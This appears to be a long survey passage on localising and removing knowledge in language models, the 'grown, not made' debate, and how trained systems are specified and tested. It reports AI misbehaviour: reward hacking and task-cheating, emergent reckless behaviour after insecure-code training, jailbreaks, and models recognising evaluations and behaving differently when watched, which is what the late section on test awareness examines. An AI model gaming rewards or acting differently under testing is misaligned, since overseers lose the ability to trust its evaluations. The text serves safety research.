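The same approach can target behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used removable neurons to absorb a tendency to cheat on tasks, in models with up to 32 billion weights.

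### Forcing most weights to zero

Routing requires someone to choose the subject in advance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make a whole network easier to separate into parts without choosing one. After each update, their algorithm keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training proceeds. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it hard for training to spread a concept over many neurons.

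The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it with every other part fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall error.

In one task, the model must close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the next token. The full circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and similar small parts) and nine connections. Keeping only circuits like this preserved the model's performance on the tasks, and removing only these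 circuits severely damaged it.

Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and the model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on them, so they may solve the problem in a similar way.

Deleting a small circuit may affect other tasks. The two neurons and the attention parts in the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The quotation task uses only nine, and the other 32 may well matter for something else. Gao and colleagues also found that in their circuits for more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

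The main drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Barez and colleagues report that sparse models are still difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Among later studies, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, unlike in ordinary models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes training models with 416 million weights, with at most 90 per cent of them set to zero. This leaves at least one weight in ten, a much milder limit than one in a thousand.

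### What experts specialise in

A mixture-of-experts model already has separate parts, but despite the name "expert", nobody assigns one part to biology and another to law. The router and the experts learn together, and a division of labour that is useful for predicting text need not match academic subjects.

Researchers have disagreed about how experts divide the work. Some found experts for broad subjects, and others found experts for grammar or particular words. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) describes an early translation-style network whose experts specialised in grammar in the half that read the input, but not in the half that wrote the output. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), experts mostly perform narrow operations. One raises the probability of likely continuations after words such as "and" and "or". Another, in the model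 OLMoE, handles legal citations, which is closer to a subject but much narrower than law.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examined the neurons inside the experts and selected, for each kind of text, the 6.25 per cent most involved in processing it. In OLMoE, the sets for different kinds of text overlapped by 24 per cent. Counting only words that occur in every kind of text raised the overlap to 48 per cent. Some of the apparent specialisation by subject therefore came from differences in vocabulary.

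The model still used partly different neurons for the same words in different subjects, so context mattered too. But many of the neurons specific to one subject were in experts that served several subjects. Deleting an expert would therefore remove some knowledge of several subjects and leave much of the knowledge of each intact.

Developers can create a more suitable division between experts after training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts with a finished model and adds eight experts to each layer. These are copies of the experts that the model uses more often for hazardous text than for general text. In further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts and the router, while general text changes only the old experts and the router. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts, which developers can then delete.

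The researchers tested this on three models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights. With the new experts, that model answered 80.8 per cent of the biology questions in WMDP correctly. Without them, it answered 32.4 per cent correctly, where guessing would give 25. Removing the experts also lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, from 80.1 to 77.2. The original model had scored 82.4, so preparing it for deletion had already lowered its score by 2.3 points.

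Part of this result comes from a different method, RMU, which Jin and colleagues also applied to the remaining weights before the final test. In a second model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score at 78.9, so the new experts did contain a distinctive part of the knowledge, but most of the fall in this model came from RMU.

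Jin and colleagues report that the biology knowledge they removed also stays removed after fine-tuning. After training on 250 million tokens of general instructions, the Qwen model scored 42.8 per cent on biology, compared with 78.3 per cent for the same model treated with RMU alone. However, the researchers kept the new experts in the model during this training and removed them afterwards, so the experts could have absorbed biology-related updates. Someone who downloaded the public version would fine-tune it without those experts, so the result is more relevant to a developer who trains the model further than to a user who wants the knowledge back.

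### A separate table for lookups

Even a mixture-of-experts model has to use its layers to recognise familiar phrases. DeepSeek's Engram, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), moves some of this work into a large table. For each token, a fixed formula called a hash turns the last two tokens into eight addresses in the table and the last three into another eight. The model fetches the 16 vectors stored there. Training adjusts these vectors along with the other weights.

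A gate controls how much of the result the network uses. It compares the fetched vectors with the token's current vector, which contains information from the rest of the text, and reduces their contribution when the two don't match. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the gate tends to open for names that span several tokens and for fixed phrases.

For example, "John the Ripper" could have its own entries in the table, so the network would not have to work out from "John", "the" and "Ripper" that they name a password cracker. The table could also learn to associate "capital of France" with Paris. But "the French capital" would lead to different entries, and if "France" and "capital" are ten words apart, no entry covers both. The network still has to connect distant words, handle new combinations and reason about what it has found.

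Engram lets a developer calculate, from a phrase alone, the addresses of the stored numbers that phrase uses. In an ordinary network, such numbers are hard to identify. Erasing them from Engram might still leave a fact associated with the phrase in the model, since nothing in the design prevents the rest of the network from learning it too. Erasing them may also affect unrelated phrases, which can share an address because the table has fewer places than there are possible phrases.

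DeepSeek designed the table mainly for efficiency. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) explains that the model can compute the addresses as soon as it has the tokens, so most of the table can stay in cheaper memory until needed. On tests with long texts, a 27-billion-weight model with Engram did substantially better than a comparable mixture-of-experts model that had reached the same training error. DeepSeek has since used Engram layers in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

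### Clean removal, cost and scale

| Design | How cleanly a part comes out | Performance lost | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing from the start of training | Close to filtering when labels are complete, and better when half are missing | About 5 per cent of computing on general text in the Wikipedia test | 5 billion weights |
| Relocation into new experts | Large fall on hazardous questions, partly due to RMU | About 1 to 6 points on MMLU compared with the original model | 35 billion weights |
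| Weight-sparse training | Small circuits for simple tasks, but with connections to other parts | 100 to 1,000 times the computing for the same ability | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Ordinary experts | Poor for whole subjects, which cross expert boundaries | None, if the aim is not removal | Commercial models |
| Lookup table | Easy to find a phrase's entries, harder to remove a fact | None reported on the long-text tests | Commercial models |

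Only the designs in the first two rows give a developer a part of the network that corresponds to a chosen subject, and both depend on people labelling text by subject. The other designs also make knowledge more local, but they localise whatever helps prediction, such as quotation marks, conjunctions or common names. A more modular network therefore won't necessarily have a module for the knowledge a developer wants to remove.

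### Abilities that may not be separable

Routing assumes that a subject has its own knowledge, which training can put in a separate place, but some abilities may consist almost entirely of general skills. Planning a dangerous experiment, for example, takes ordinary biology, arithmetic and the ability to follow a laboratory procedure. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing an ability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same knowledge, and claim only that routing might reduce the harm. Roland and colleagues go a little further and write that clean separation may be impossible with any method when a harmful ability overlaps heavily with useful ones.

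Their own experiments show how much a model can pick up indirectly. They trained a model on children's stories, leaving out any classed as being about a deadline or time limit. It still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model that was 65 per cent of the way through training. Most of what it needed was presumably general knowledge of English and of how stories work, which a module for deadlines could not have held.

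But this kind of overlap may shrink in larger models. Roland and colleagues found that, as filtered models grew, they fell further behind ordinary ones on the missing subjects. They suggest that small models mostly learn general language from any text, while larger ones learn more about the specific subject. If so, larger models would have more specialised knowledge to isolate. However, they measured how well the models predicted text, and a model that predicts virology papers poorly might still reason its way to a dangerous answer.

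In Jin and colleagues' experiments, scores also fell most in subjects that overlap with the removed knowledge. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 per cent of MMLU's questions, but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the fall in the overall score after the removal of hazardous biology. This is better than damaging every subject equally, but medical students would notice worse answers in their field.

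*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a more extreme overlap in two ordinarily trained Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. When attention heads were removed, one or two of them accounted for most of the fall in scores on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but removing those heads also severely reduced MMLU scores. The researchers think these heads help with multiple-choice questions that require knowledge of any subject. They found no such shared heads in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, but no method they tried greatly reduced its scores on the hazardous subjects either. The overlap in the smaller models may therefore reflect the multiple-choice format as much as the knowledge being tested.

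Removing facts perfectly would still leave a model with the general skills needed to use them. Shilov and colleagues expect that their model could use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt, as filtered models can.

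## What it means to say that models are grown, not made

Developers who reserve neurons for virology decide where a network will keep that subject, but training still sets the weights, and nobody knows beforehand what each neuron will do. People who say that models are grown, not made usually mean that developers choose some of a network's features and training determines the others.

### Where the phrase comes from

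The engineering version of the idea came first and did not compare models to plants. In November 2017 Karpathy, then at Tesla, published "Software 2.0", an essay that divided software into code that people write (1.0) and code that an optimisation procedure writes, usually by training a neural network (2.0). According to Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, 2.0 developers spend less time designing algorithms and more time collecting large, varied and clean datasets. Karpathy saw this mainly as an advance in programming. In a restatement that Willison (2025) quotes, he says it lets people write programs they could never hope to write by hand.

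Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, popularised the biological version. "We don't program, we don't make them, we grow them," he says of neural networks in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He compares the architecture to a scaffold and the training objective to the light that the network grows towards. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), reports Olah's phrase as "grown more than they are built" and compares training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. A gardener chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape.

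Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, its chapter "Grown, Not Crafted" explains how training works. A month later, Clark (2025) called AI "more akin to something grown than something made" in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark, like Amodei, co-founded Anthropic, which builds these systems, while Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody should build more powerful ones.

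The comparison with plants is loose in two ways. An acorn contains inherited instructions that reliably produce an oak, whereas a network starts from random weights. Olah's image of a scaffold and light also leaves out the training data. Most language models are first trained to predict the next token, so that objective can't explain why one writes French and another writes Python.

### Training as compiling without source code

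Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler then translates it into a binary, a long list of instructions for the processor that hardly anyone can read. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, pointed out that training goes straight from the goal to the binary:

| Conventional program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Goal or design document | Training objective |
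| Source code | Nothing |
| Compiled binary | Weights |
| Processor that runs the binary | Architecture |
| Variables | Neurons, or combinations of neurons, that represent features |
| State of the program as it runs | Activations |

Karpathy made the same comparison but put the dataset in the place of source code, writing that training "compiles the dataset into the binary". Crosley quotes this passage and concludes that the dataset is the source code. The two versions are compatible because a dataset is the compiler's input, as source code is, but it lacks source code's statement of what the program will do, which lets someone check the program without running it.

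Suppose a training set has only two examples, in which the input 0 gives 0 and the input 2 gives 4. A network that doubles its input fits both perfectly, and so does one that squares it, but given the input 3, the first outputs 6 and the second outputs 9. The examples don't determine which function the network learns, as a line of source code like "multiply x by 2" would. A real dataset has trillions of tokens and rules out far more possibilities, but it still doesn't determine what the model will do with a prompt unlike anything in it.

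In this comparison, interpretability researchers are trying to recover source code from a binary. Olah guesses that any interesting network would be harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, even for someone who started out knowing nothing about the kernel. He doesn't think this makes the task impossible, and he reports that researchers understood the curve detectors in InceptionV1 well enough to rewrite that circuit from scratch. The rewritten circuit is source code in the full sense, but it covers only a small part of a network with about 10,000 neurons.

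### Four claims in one slogan

People use "grown, not made" to assert some or all of the following:

1. People write the architecture, the data pipeline and the training objective, but not the weights.
2. Nobody specified or foresaw the mechanisms that result.
3. So there is no design record that links a behaviour to its cause.
4. So developers cannot reliably set or predict behaviour beyond what they test.

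Someone can accept the claim about weights and reject the one about behaviour, so they need separate arguments.

### Who writes the weights

People can write weights by hand, as in the small network for "wig" and "leg" in the first section, but nobody does this for a language model. The objection to the slogan is that developers choose much more than it suggests. Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's model Claude, told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Claude's training covered how to explain the limits of a relationship between a person and an AI, such as that Claude won't remember the conversation. Claude explains this because people at Anthropic wanted it to. This weakens Amodei's contrast with ordinary software, where a video-game character says a line because a human programmed it.

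Some developers want still more control. Eric Ho, the founder of Goodfire, says in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that his company's tools let people design a network rather than just grow it from data. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, his colleague Dan Balsam describes finding a feature that some training data would strengthen, and then preventing training from strengthening it.

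All of these are choices about what training should produce, and the training algorithm determines how the model does it. Anthropic chose to have Claude explain its limits, but didn't choose which neurons would detect when an explanation was needed. If Claude started adding that explanation to short stories about friendly robots, Anthropic would probably change some training examples, train again and see whether that helped. A programmer with the same problem would look for the faulty condition in the source code. People don't write the weights, but that doesn't mean they have little say in the result.

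### Whether anyone foresaw the mechanisms

Large conventional programs also surprise their authors, and often stay in use after everyone who understood them has left. A programmer quoted on the blog Global Nerdy describes such systems as "patches on top of patches on top of patches". The people who change these systems don't fully understand them and weren't there when the systems grew.

AI-written code makes this more common. Howard (2025), in *Build to Last*, worries that developers are abandoning the practices that lead to understanding, while chief executives boast of 10,000 lines of AI-written code a day. Manning's *The shift* calls the result "comprehension debt", which builds up when code works but no one can explain why.

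The usual reply is that somebody once had a reason for every line of code. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could have told you exactly what each number in it meant. But Deep Blue is a favourable example. The reply is weaker for an insurance system that hundreds of people have patched, and it fails for AI-written code, because no person had a reason for each line.

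But AI-written code still has named variables and separate instructions, and each instruction has a defined effect. A newcomer can learn how the code works by reading it slowly, but can't learn how a language model works by reading its weights that way. The important difference is therefore whether people can read the code or weights, not whether a person intended every part of them.

People can also predict mechanisms that nobody specified. Olah says every vision model he has looked at contains curve detectors, which biologists have also found in monkeys. He and his colleagues also found units that detect boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, and biologists later found these in rodents. Anyone training a new vision model can therefore expect it to develop curve detectors. Olah thinks many systems may settle on the same concepts because those are the simplest way to describe the world,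 but he calls this "wild speculation" based on a few data points. Curve detectors are also very different from the mechanisms that let a model plan or deceive, which people would most like to predict.

### The missing design record

If a bank's program charges a customer twice, an engineer can find the line of code responsible, see who wrote it, and perhaps read a note explaining why. No such line exists when a language model invents a court case. Amodei says this already keeps AI out of some uses, such as mortgage assessments, where the law sometimes requires an explanation that developers can't give.

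Things without a design record can still be studied. In October 2026, Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, compared neural networks to early steam engines. For a long time people knew only that the engines worked, but studying them scientifically eventually led to thermodynamics. Today's ignorance about networks therefore need not be permanent.

The comparison with steam engines is slightly off, because people designed them. A builder could say what every valve was for but had no theory of heat. AI researchers know the training rule and every step of the arithmetic, but not what most of the parts are for. Biology is a closer match. Animals don't come with a design record either, but physiologists still worked out what the heart does. As Ball notes, AI researchers also have perfect information about what happens inside a network, which biologists never have about an animal.

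Yudkowsky and Soares use the same advantage to argue that networks must be hard to understand. Biochemists can't read out the position of every atom in an internal organ, yet they understand organs far better than anyone understands AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that biochemistry is much older and has had far more money, which could explain much of the gap. They guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be. That range spans a factor of 100, so the guess is better evidence of their pessimism than of the field's progress.

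They also describe a case in which researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, did trace a mistake to a likely cause. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct chose 9.11 when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. The researchers had already used AI to describe what activated each of the model's neurons. Neurons associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses were among the most active on this question. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

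This diagnosis would be more convincing if suppressing other, equally active neurons left the answer wrong, because a question with only two possible answers is easy to flip. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but observed that the same mistake would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. Finding a cause without a design record is still possible, but it takes longer and the conclusion is less certain.

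Developers can also record a model's growth by keeping the training texts, their order, and copies of the model saved during training. Elhelo and colleagues used such copies to follow facts through training. This record can show when a behaviour appeared and which texts the model had just been trained on. Unlike a programmer's note, it can't give anyone's reason for including a mechanism, because nobody had one.

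### Setting and predicting behaviour

The other three claims don't imply that developers can't predict what a network will do. The network for "wig" and "leg" accepts only eight strings, so someone who trained it with no idea how it works could still learn everything it will do by trying all eight. Conversely, Deep Blue's engineers knew what every number meant but couldn't say which move it would play without running it. They could predict only that its moves would be legal and aimed at winning.

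Developers would like to set limits of this kind for language models. This is hard because they can't try every possible prompt, and they have no source code from which to work out how a model would respond to the rest. Amodei gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into doing what its developers tried to prevent. At present, people find jailbreaks only by chance or by searching for them.

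The best objection is that people may be able to trust a model without reading its weights, just as a farmer can trust a sheepdog without seeing its genome. People bred reliable sheepdogs for centuries without knowing that genes existed. They chose the parents, watched the puppies and kept the ones that herded well. Developers do much the same when they train a model, test it, and change the data or the objective if they dislike the result.

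But breeders get what they select for, which may not be what they want. Clark recalls a 2016 OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score. The boat left the course and went round in circles, repeatedly hitting a barrel that gave points, crashing into walls and catching fire. It never finished the race. According to O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI*, Karpathy now says that Software 1.0 easily automates what you can specify, and Software 2.0 easily automates what you can verify. The researchers could verify the boat's score, but the score was a slightly wrong measure of how well it raced.

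Selecting for one trait can also bring others. In *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, Jeffrey describes OpenAI research in which training a model to write insecure code also made it toxic or sarcastic and led it to give reckless advice on other subjects. The training had strengthened activity linked to several kinds of bad behaviour. Tests on code alone would have missed most of these changes in behaviour.

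Breeders have some protection against such surprises. A puppy is usually a lot like its parents, and a bad trait spreads only one litter at a time. Clark describes AI companies as growing a larger system each time and then testing it to see what it can do. Breeders also don't have to worry that a dog will herd well only while the judge is watching, whereas a model might behave well only while it is being tested. This is roughly why Amodei thinks behavioural tests are unreliable for detecting deception. He compares them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

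The breeding comparison shows that the claim is too strong if it means developers have no control outside their exact tests. A model that has correctly answered thousands of questions about European capitals will probably get the next one right. Developers can be less confident when a new situation is less like the tested ones, and it is hard to tell which similarities matter without knowing how the model produces its answers.

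### From "grown" to "opaque"

Ball begins with what he calls a truism, that we don't understand language models because they are "grown, like a plant, rather than constructed, like a bridge". This reasoning assumes that people can't understand what they have grown. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job, that assumption is false, because training has produced parts that people can understand even though nobody designed them. Arora and colleagues' work on sparse circuits of neurons suggests the same.

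Ball presents Cammarata's work as a reason to take seriously the idea that models are grown. He imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. Italy produces all of these, though the list looks random at first. A network learning to predict text might group things this way, even though a person wouldn't. The test would be whether the neuron also responds to other Italian products and ignores the same goods from Spain. Ball warns that Cammarata may well be wrong, or right about neurons but wrong about what follows.

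Understanding individual neurons still wouldn't be enough to understand the whole model. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to understanding a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who knew everything about its atoms might have no idea what it did. Researchers already know the arithmetic a network performs and may soon have good labels for many of its parts, but they would still have to explain how those parts together produce a conversation.

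We also can't infer that something is easy to understand because people made it. A binary is very hard to understand once its source code is lost, even though people wrote every line of that code. Growing a model under different conditions can make it easier to understand, as weight-sparse training did for small models, though it required much more compute.

A weaker version of the inference holds up. Ordinary training rewards good predictions and, as Amodei observes, isn't designed to keep the result readable to people. When researchers find a readable neuron, its readability is a side effect, and the next model may not have one.

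### From "distributed" to "grown"

People sometimes treat "distributed" and "grown" as two words for the same messiness. But examples exist of all four combinations:

| | Local | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Made | A computer keyboard, with one key for each character | The ASCII code, in which no single bit stands for a letter |
| Grown | A neuron for one person in a trained network | Hinton and colleagues' trained network for 20 words |

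Engineers have good reasons to design distributed codes, such as recovering a message when some of its bits are damaged, and things that grow often have local functions. The heart pumps blood and the kidneys filter it, although nobody designed them. Olah recalls that at one point during his time at OpenAI, every network he and his colleagues examined had a neuron for Donald Trump, which responded both to pictures of his face and to his written name. Only some had neurons for Barack Obama or the Clintons. This is an anecdote from an interview, not a count, but one such neuron is enough to show that training can produce a local code.

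Grown systems do tend to be distributed, probably because training doesn't require functions to be kept separate, whereas engineers separate them so that they can repair one without disturbing the rest. But a researcher who assumed that every grown network must be distributed would have had no reason to look for the "super weight", whose removal wrecks a whole model.

### What people conclude for safety

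Amodei traces many of the risks of AI to the opacity of models and concludes that researchers must learn to understand how models work inside before they become overwhelmingly powerful. He calls this a race, and by his own 2025 estimates researchers were behind. He expected a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but thought that systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted more interpretability research, laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips to give researchers more time.

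Clark draws a more political conclusion. He says he is deeply afraid of systems that nobody fully understands, but also optimistic that developers can make them work for people. He wants the public to force companies to share what they know about jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

Ball is more hopeful about what understanding would bring. If researchers solved interpretability, he writes, developers could switch off the parts of a model responsible for cheating and deceiving, and monitor the rest while people use it. This assumes that those parts are separate from the useful ones. The experiments on removing knowledge suggest that they often are not, and deception may well draw on the same understanding of other people that makes a model a good tutor.

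Goodfire wants to use interpretability earlier, during training, so that developers leave less to chance. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026) describes Goodfire's proof of concept, which uses probes and reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). But a model rewarded for satisfying a probe may learn to hallucinate in ways the probe doesn't detect. Developers could then no longer rely on the probe to check the model.

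Yudkowsky and Soares use the slogan to argue for a ban. Lawfare lists "grown, not crafted" among the core sources of danger in their argument, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their conclusion that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default. They want a billion dollars spent on interpretability but don't think it would be enough, because someone could read a model's reasoning and still not know how to change it. Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact gave little help in editing it. This slightly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, although changing one fact is much easier than changing a system's goals.

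## Specifying and testing a trained system

Developers have to decide whether a network is fit to use long before anyone can explain how all of it works. With conventional software, engineers check the program against written requirements, build it from modules they can change separately, and test the different paths through the code. These methods rely on source code that somebody wrote for a purpose, and a trained network has no such code.

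### Specification

A bank might require its loan program to reject applicants under 18. A programmer writes a line that compares the applicant's age with 18, and a reviewer can check that line against the requirement.

The developers of a language model express what they want in several places. The training data supplies text to imitate, a reward gives some answers higher scores than others, and a written document describes how the model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are published examples of such documents. These sources can conflict. If a user asks whether a mediocre poem is good, the document may require honesty, while the people who rated answers during training may have preferred compliments. Training will produce some compromise that nobody chose. A reviewer can compare the model's answers with the document, but can't find a line of code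 that implements honesty.

Even a clear target usually leaves a lot open. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data kept back from training. Those models can still behave very differently in use. For example, two invented spam filters might come from the same procedure, started from different random weights:

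| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 9,900 English test messages | 495 | 445 |
| Errors on 100 Welsh test messages | 5 | 55 |
| Error rate on the whole test | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate in an office where half the messages are in Welsh | 5% | about 30% |

If the only requirement is 95 per cent accuracy on the test, both filters meet it. Both had the same training data, and filter A learned enough from it, so the difference between them doesn't come from a lack of Welsh in that data. Nothing in the procedure favoured A.

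D'Amour and colleagues found this problem in image recognition, language processing and several medical uses. In one experiment, they trained networks to grade eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point. The networks did about equally well on the usual photographs, but their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

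The remedy is to add requirements, such as a minimum score on Welsh messages or on each type of camera. This works only for differences that somebody thinks to check. It is also harder with a large language model, because training one is so expensive that developers seldom train several to compare. They see only one of the models their procedure could have produced, and have little idea how different the others would have been.

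### Modularity

Each module of a conventional program has an interface that specifies its inputs and outputs. One team can rewrite a module without consulting the others as long as the new version still conforms to the interface.

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, argued that machine learning erodes such boundaries and leads to large maintenance costs. They illustrate their principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", with a model that has many inputs. If the typical values of one input change, the weights on all the others may change too, and adding or removing an input can have the same effect.

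Improving one part can make the whole system worse. Imagine a system that estimates a room's temperature by averaging two thermometers, one accurate and one that reads 2 degrees too high. The average is 1 degree too high, so training makes the system subtract 1. An engineer then replaces the faulty thermometer with an accurate one, and the estimate becomes 1 degree too low. Retraining would correct this, but might cause errors in another program that had adjusted to the low estimates.

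Conventional software has the same problem when one module works around another's bug, but a programmer has to write that workaround, and other programmers can find it. Training adds workarounds wherever they lower the error, and nobody lists them.

Language models read raw text, so they have no list of separate inputs like the one in Sculley and colleagues' example. The nearest equivalent is a change to the training data or the weights. Several 2025 and 2026 results in earlier sections suggest that the effects of such changes spread. Training a model to write insecure code also led it to give reckless advice on other subjects, a thousand successive edits made current editing methods fail badly, and removing hazardous biology lowered a model's scores most in medicine and neighbouring fields. But Roland and colleagues' removable modules suggest that a change to one part of a language model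 doesn't have to affect everything else, if developers plan for it before training.

Replacing the whole model can also cause problems, even when the new one is better overall. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and its successor answers 920, the successor may have gained 20 answers and lost none, or gained 70 and lost 50. The score is the same either way, but in the second case the product gets worse for customers who relied on the lost answers. Developers therefore have to treat the whole model as a single component, record the exact version in use, and rerun their tests after any change, comparing the results question by question.

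### Testing by sampling

A unit test runs a small part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. For the bank's age rule, testing one applicant aged 17 and another aged 18 runs both branches of the code. Engineers can also infer the result for an applicant aged 12 from the test at 17, because they can see in the source code that the program treats both ages the same way. Structural coverage is the share of the code that the tests run.

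Structural coverage means almost nothing for a network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace companies, point out that a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage because every input goes through the same multiplications and additions. If testers instead count each neuron as a branch that can be on or off, even 100 neurons could have far too many combinations to test.

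Evaluators instead take a sample of the model's behaviour. If the model fails with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 trials, this comes to just under 5 per cent. A model that bad, or worse, would therefore pass all 3,000 trials less than 5 per cent of the time. This is what evaluators mean when they say, after 3,000 trials without a failure, that they have 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, the limit is close to 3/n:

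| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The true number of failures may be far lower than the figure in the last column, but the trials can't rule that figure out. To show that a model will fail no more than about once in all its uses, evaluators would need three times as many trials as uses. This is not feasible for a chatbot with millions of users, at least for failures that a person has to judge.

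The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 questions in 30 wordings each, and the model gets either all or none of the wordings of each question right, there are only 100 independent trials and the limit rises to 3 per cent. The calculation also fails if developers find a mistake, train the model to avoid it and run the same 3,000 prompts again. A perfect score would then partly reflect training on the test, so the developers need new prompts.

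Most importantly, the tests have to resemble real use. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are all short, but a tenth of real conversations are long, and the model fails in 1 in 50 of those. It could pass every test and still fail 20,000 times in 10 million uses, twice the supposed maximum. People who look for failures make the sample even less representative, because a prompt that almost nobody would write by chance can become common once someone posts it online.

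### Models that can tell they are being tested

A test with realistic questions can still be a poor sample of a model's behaviour if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognise evaluations. It provides a way to measure this ability and how easy each benchmark is to recognise.

They also found that earlier measurements depended heavily on how researchers made them. Researchers typically show a model transcripts of tests and of real use, and ask which are which. The choice of model that wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in the results, and could change which models appeared most aware of being tested. A model may partly be recognising another chatbot's style. The wording of the question also matters, since a prompt that worked well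 on one model could do little better than guessing on another. Rankings of models by their awareness are therefore less trustworthy than the finding that many models have some awareness of being tested.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a linear probe on the residual stream could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in six models. Given one random prompt of each kind, the probe at each model's best layer identified which was which more than 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. This doesn't show that the models use the difference, and the probe may have picked up something ordinary, such as the tidier wording of exam questions.

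Some models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator refused to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model did this too often for the results to be reliable. Training a model not to mention tests would remove this warning, but the model might still recognise when it is being tested.

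If a model recognises 80 per cent of 3,000 tests and is always careful when it does, only the other 600 show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. With no failures in those 600, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 1 in 200, which allows about 50,000 failures in 10 million uses. If the model recognises every test, the results set no limit. Few researchers would claim that today's models are this consistent, but an evaluator who sees only good behaviour can't tell which case applies.

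### What a proof can cover

A mathematical proof avoids this problem because it covers every input in a chosen range, whether or not the input looks like a test. A verification problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. For example, the claim might be that a network will still recognise a particular picture of a 7 if no pixel changes by more than 2 per cent. A program called a verifier tries to prove the claim or find a counterexample within a time limit.

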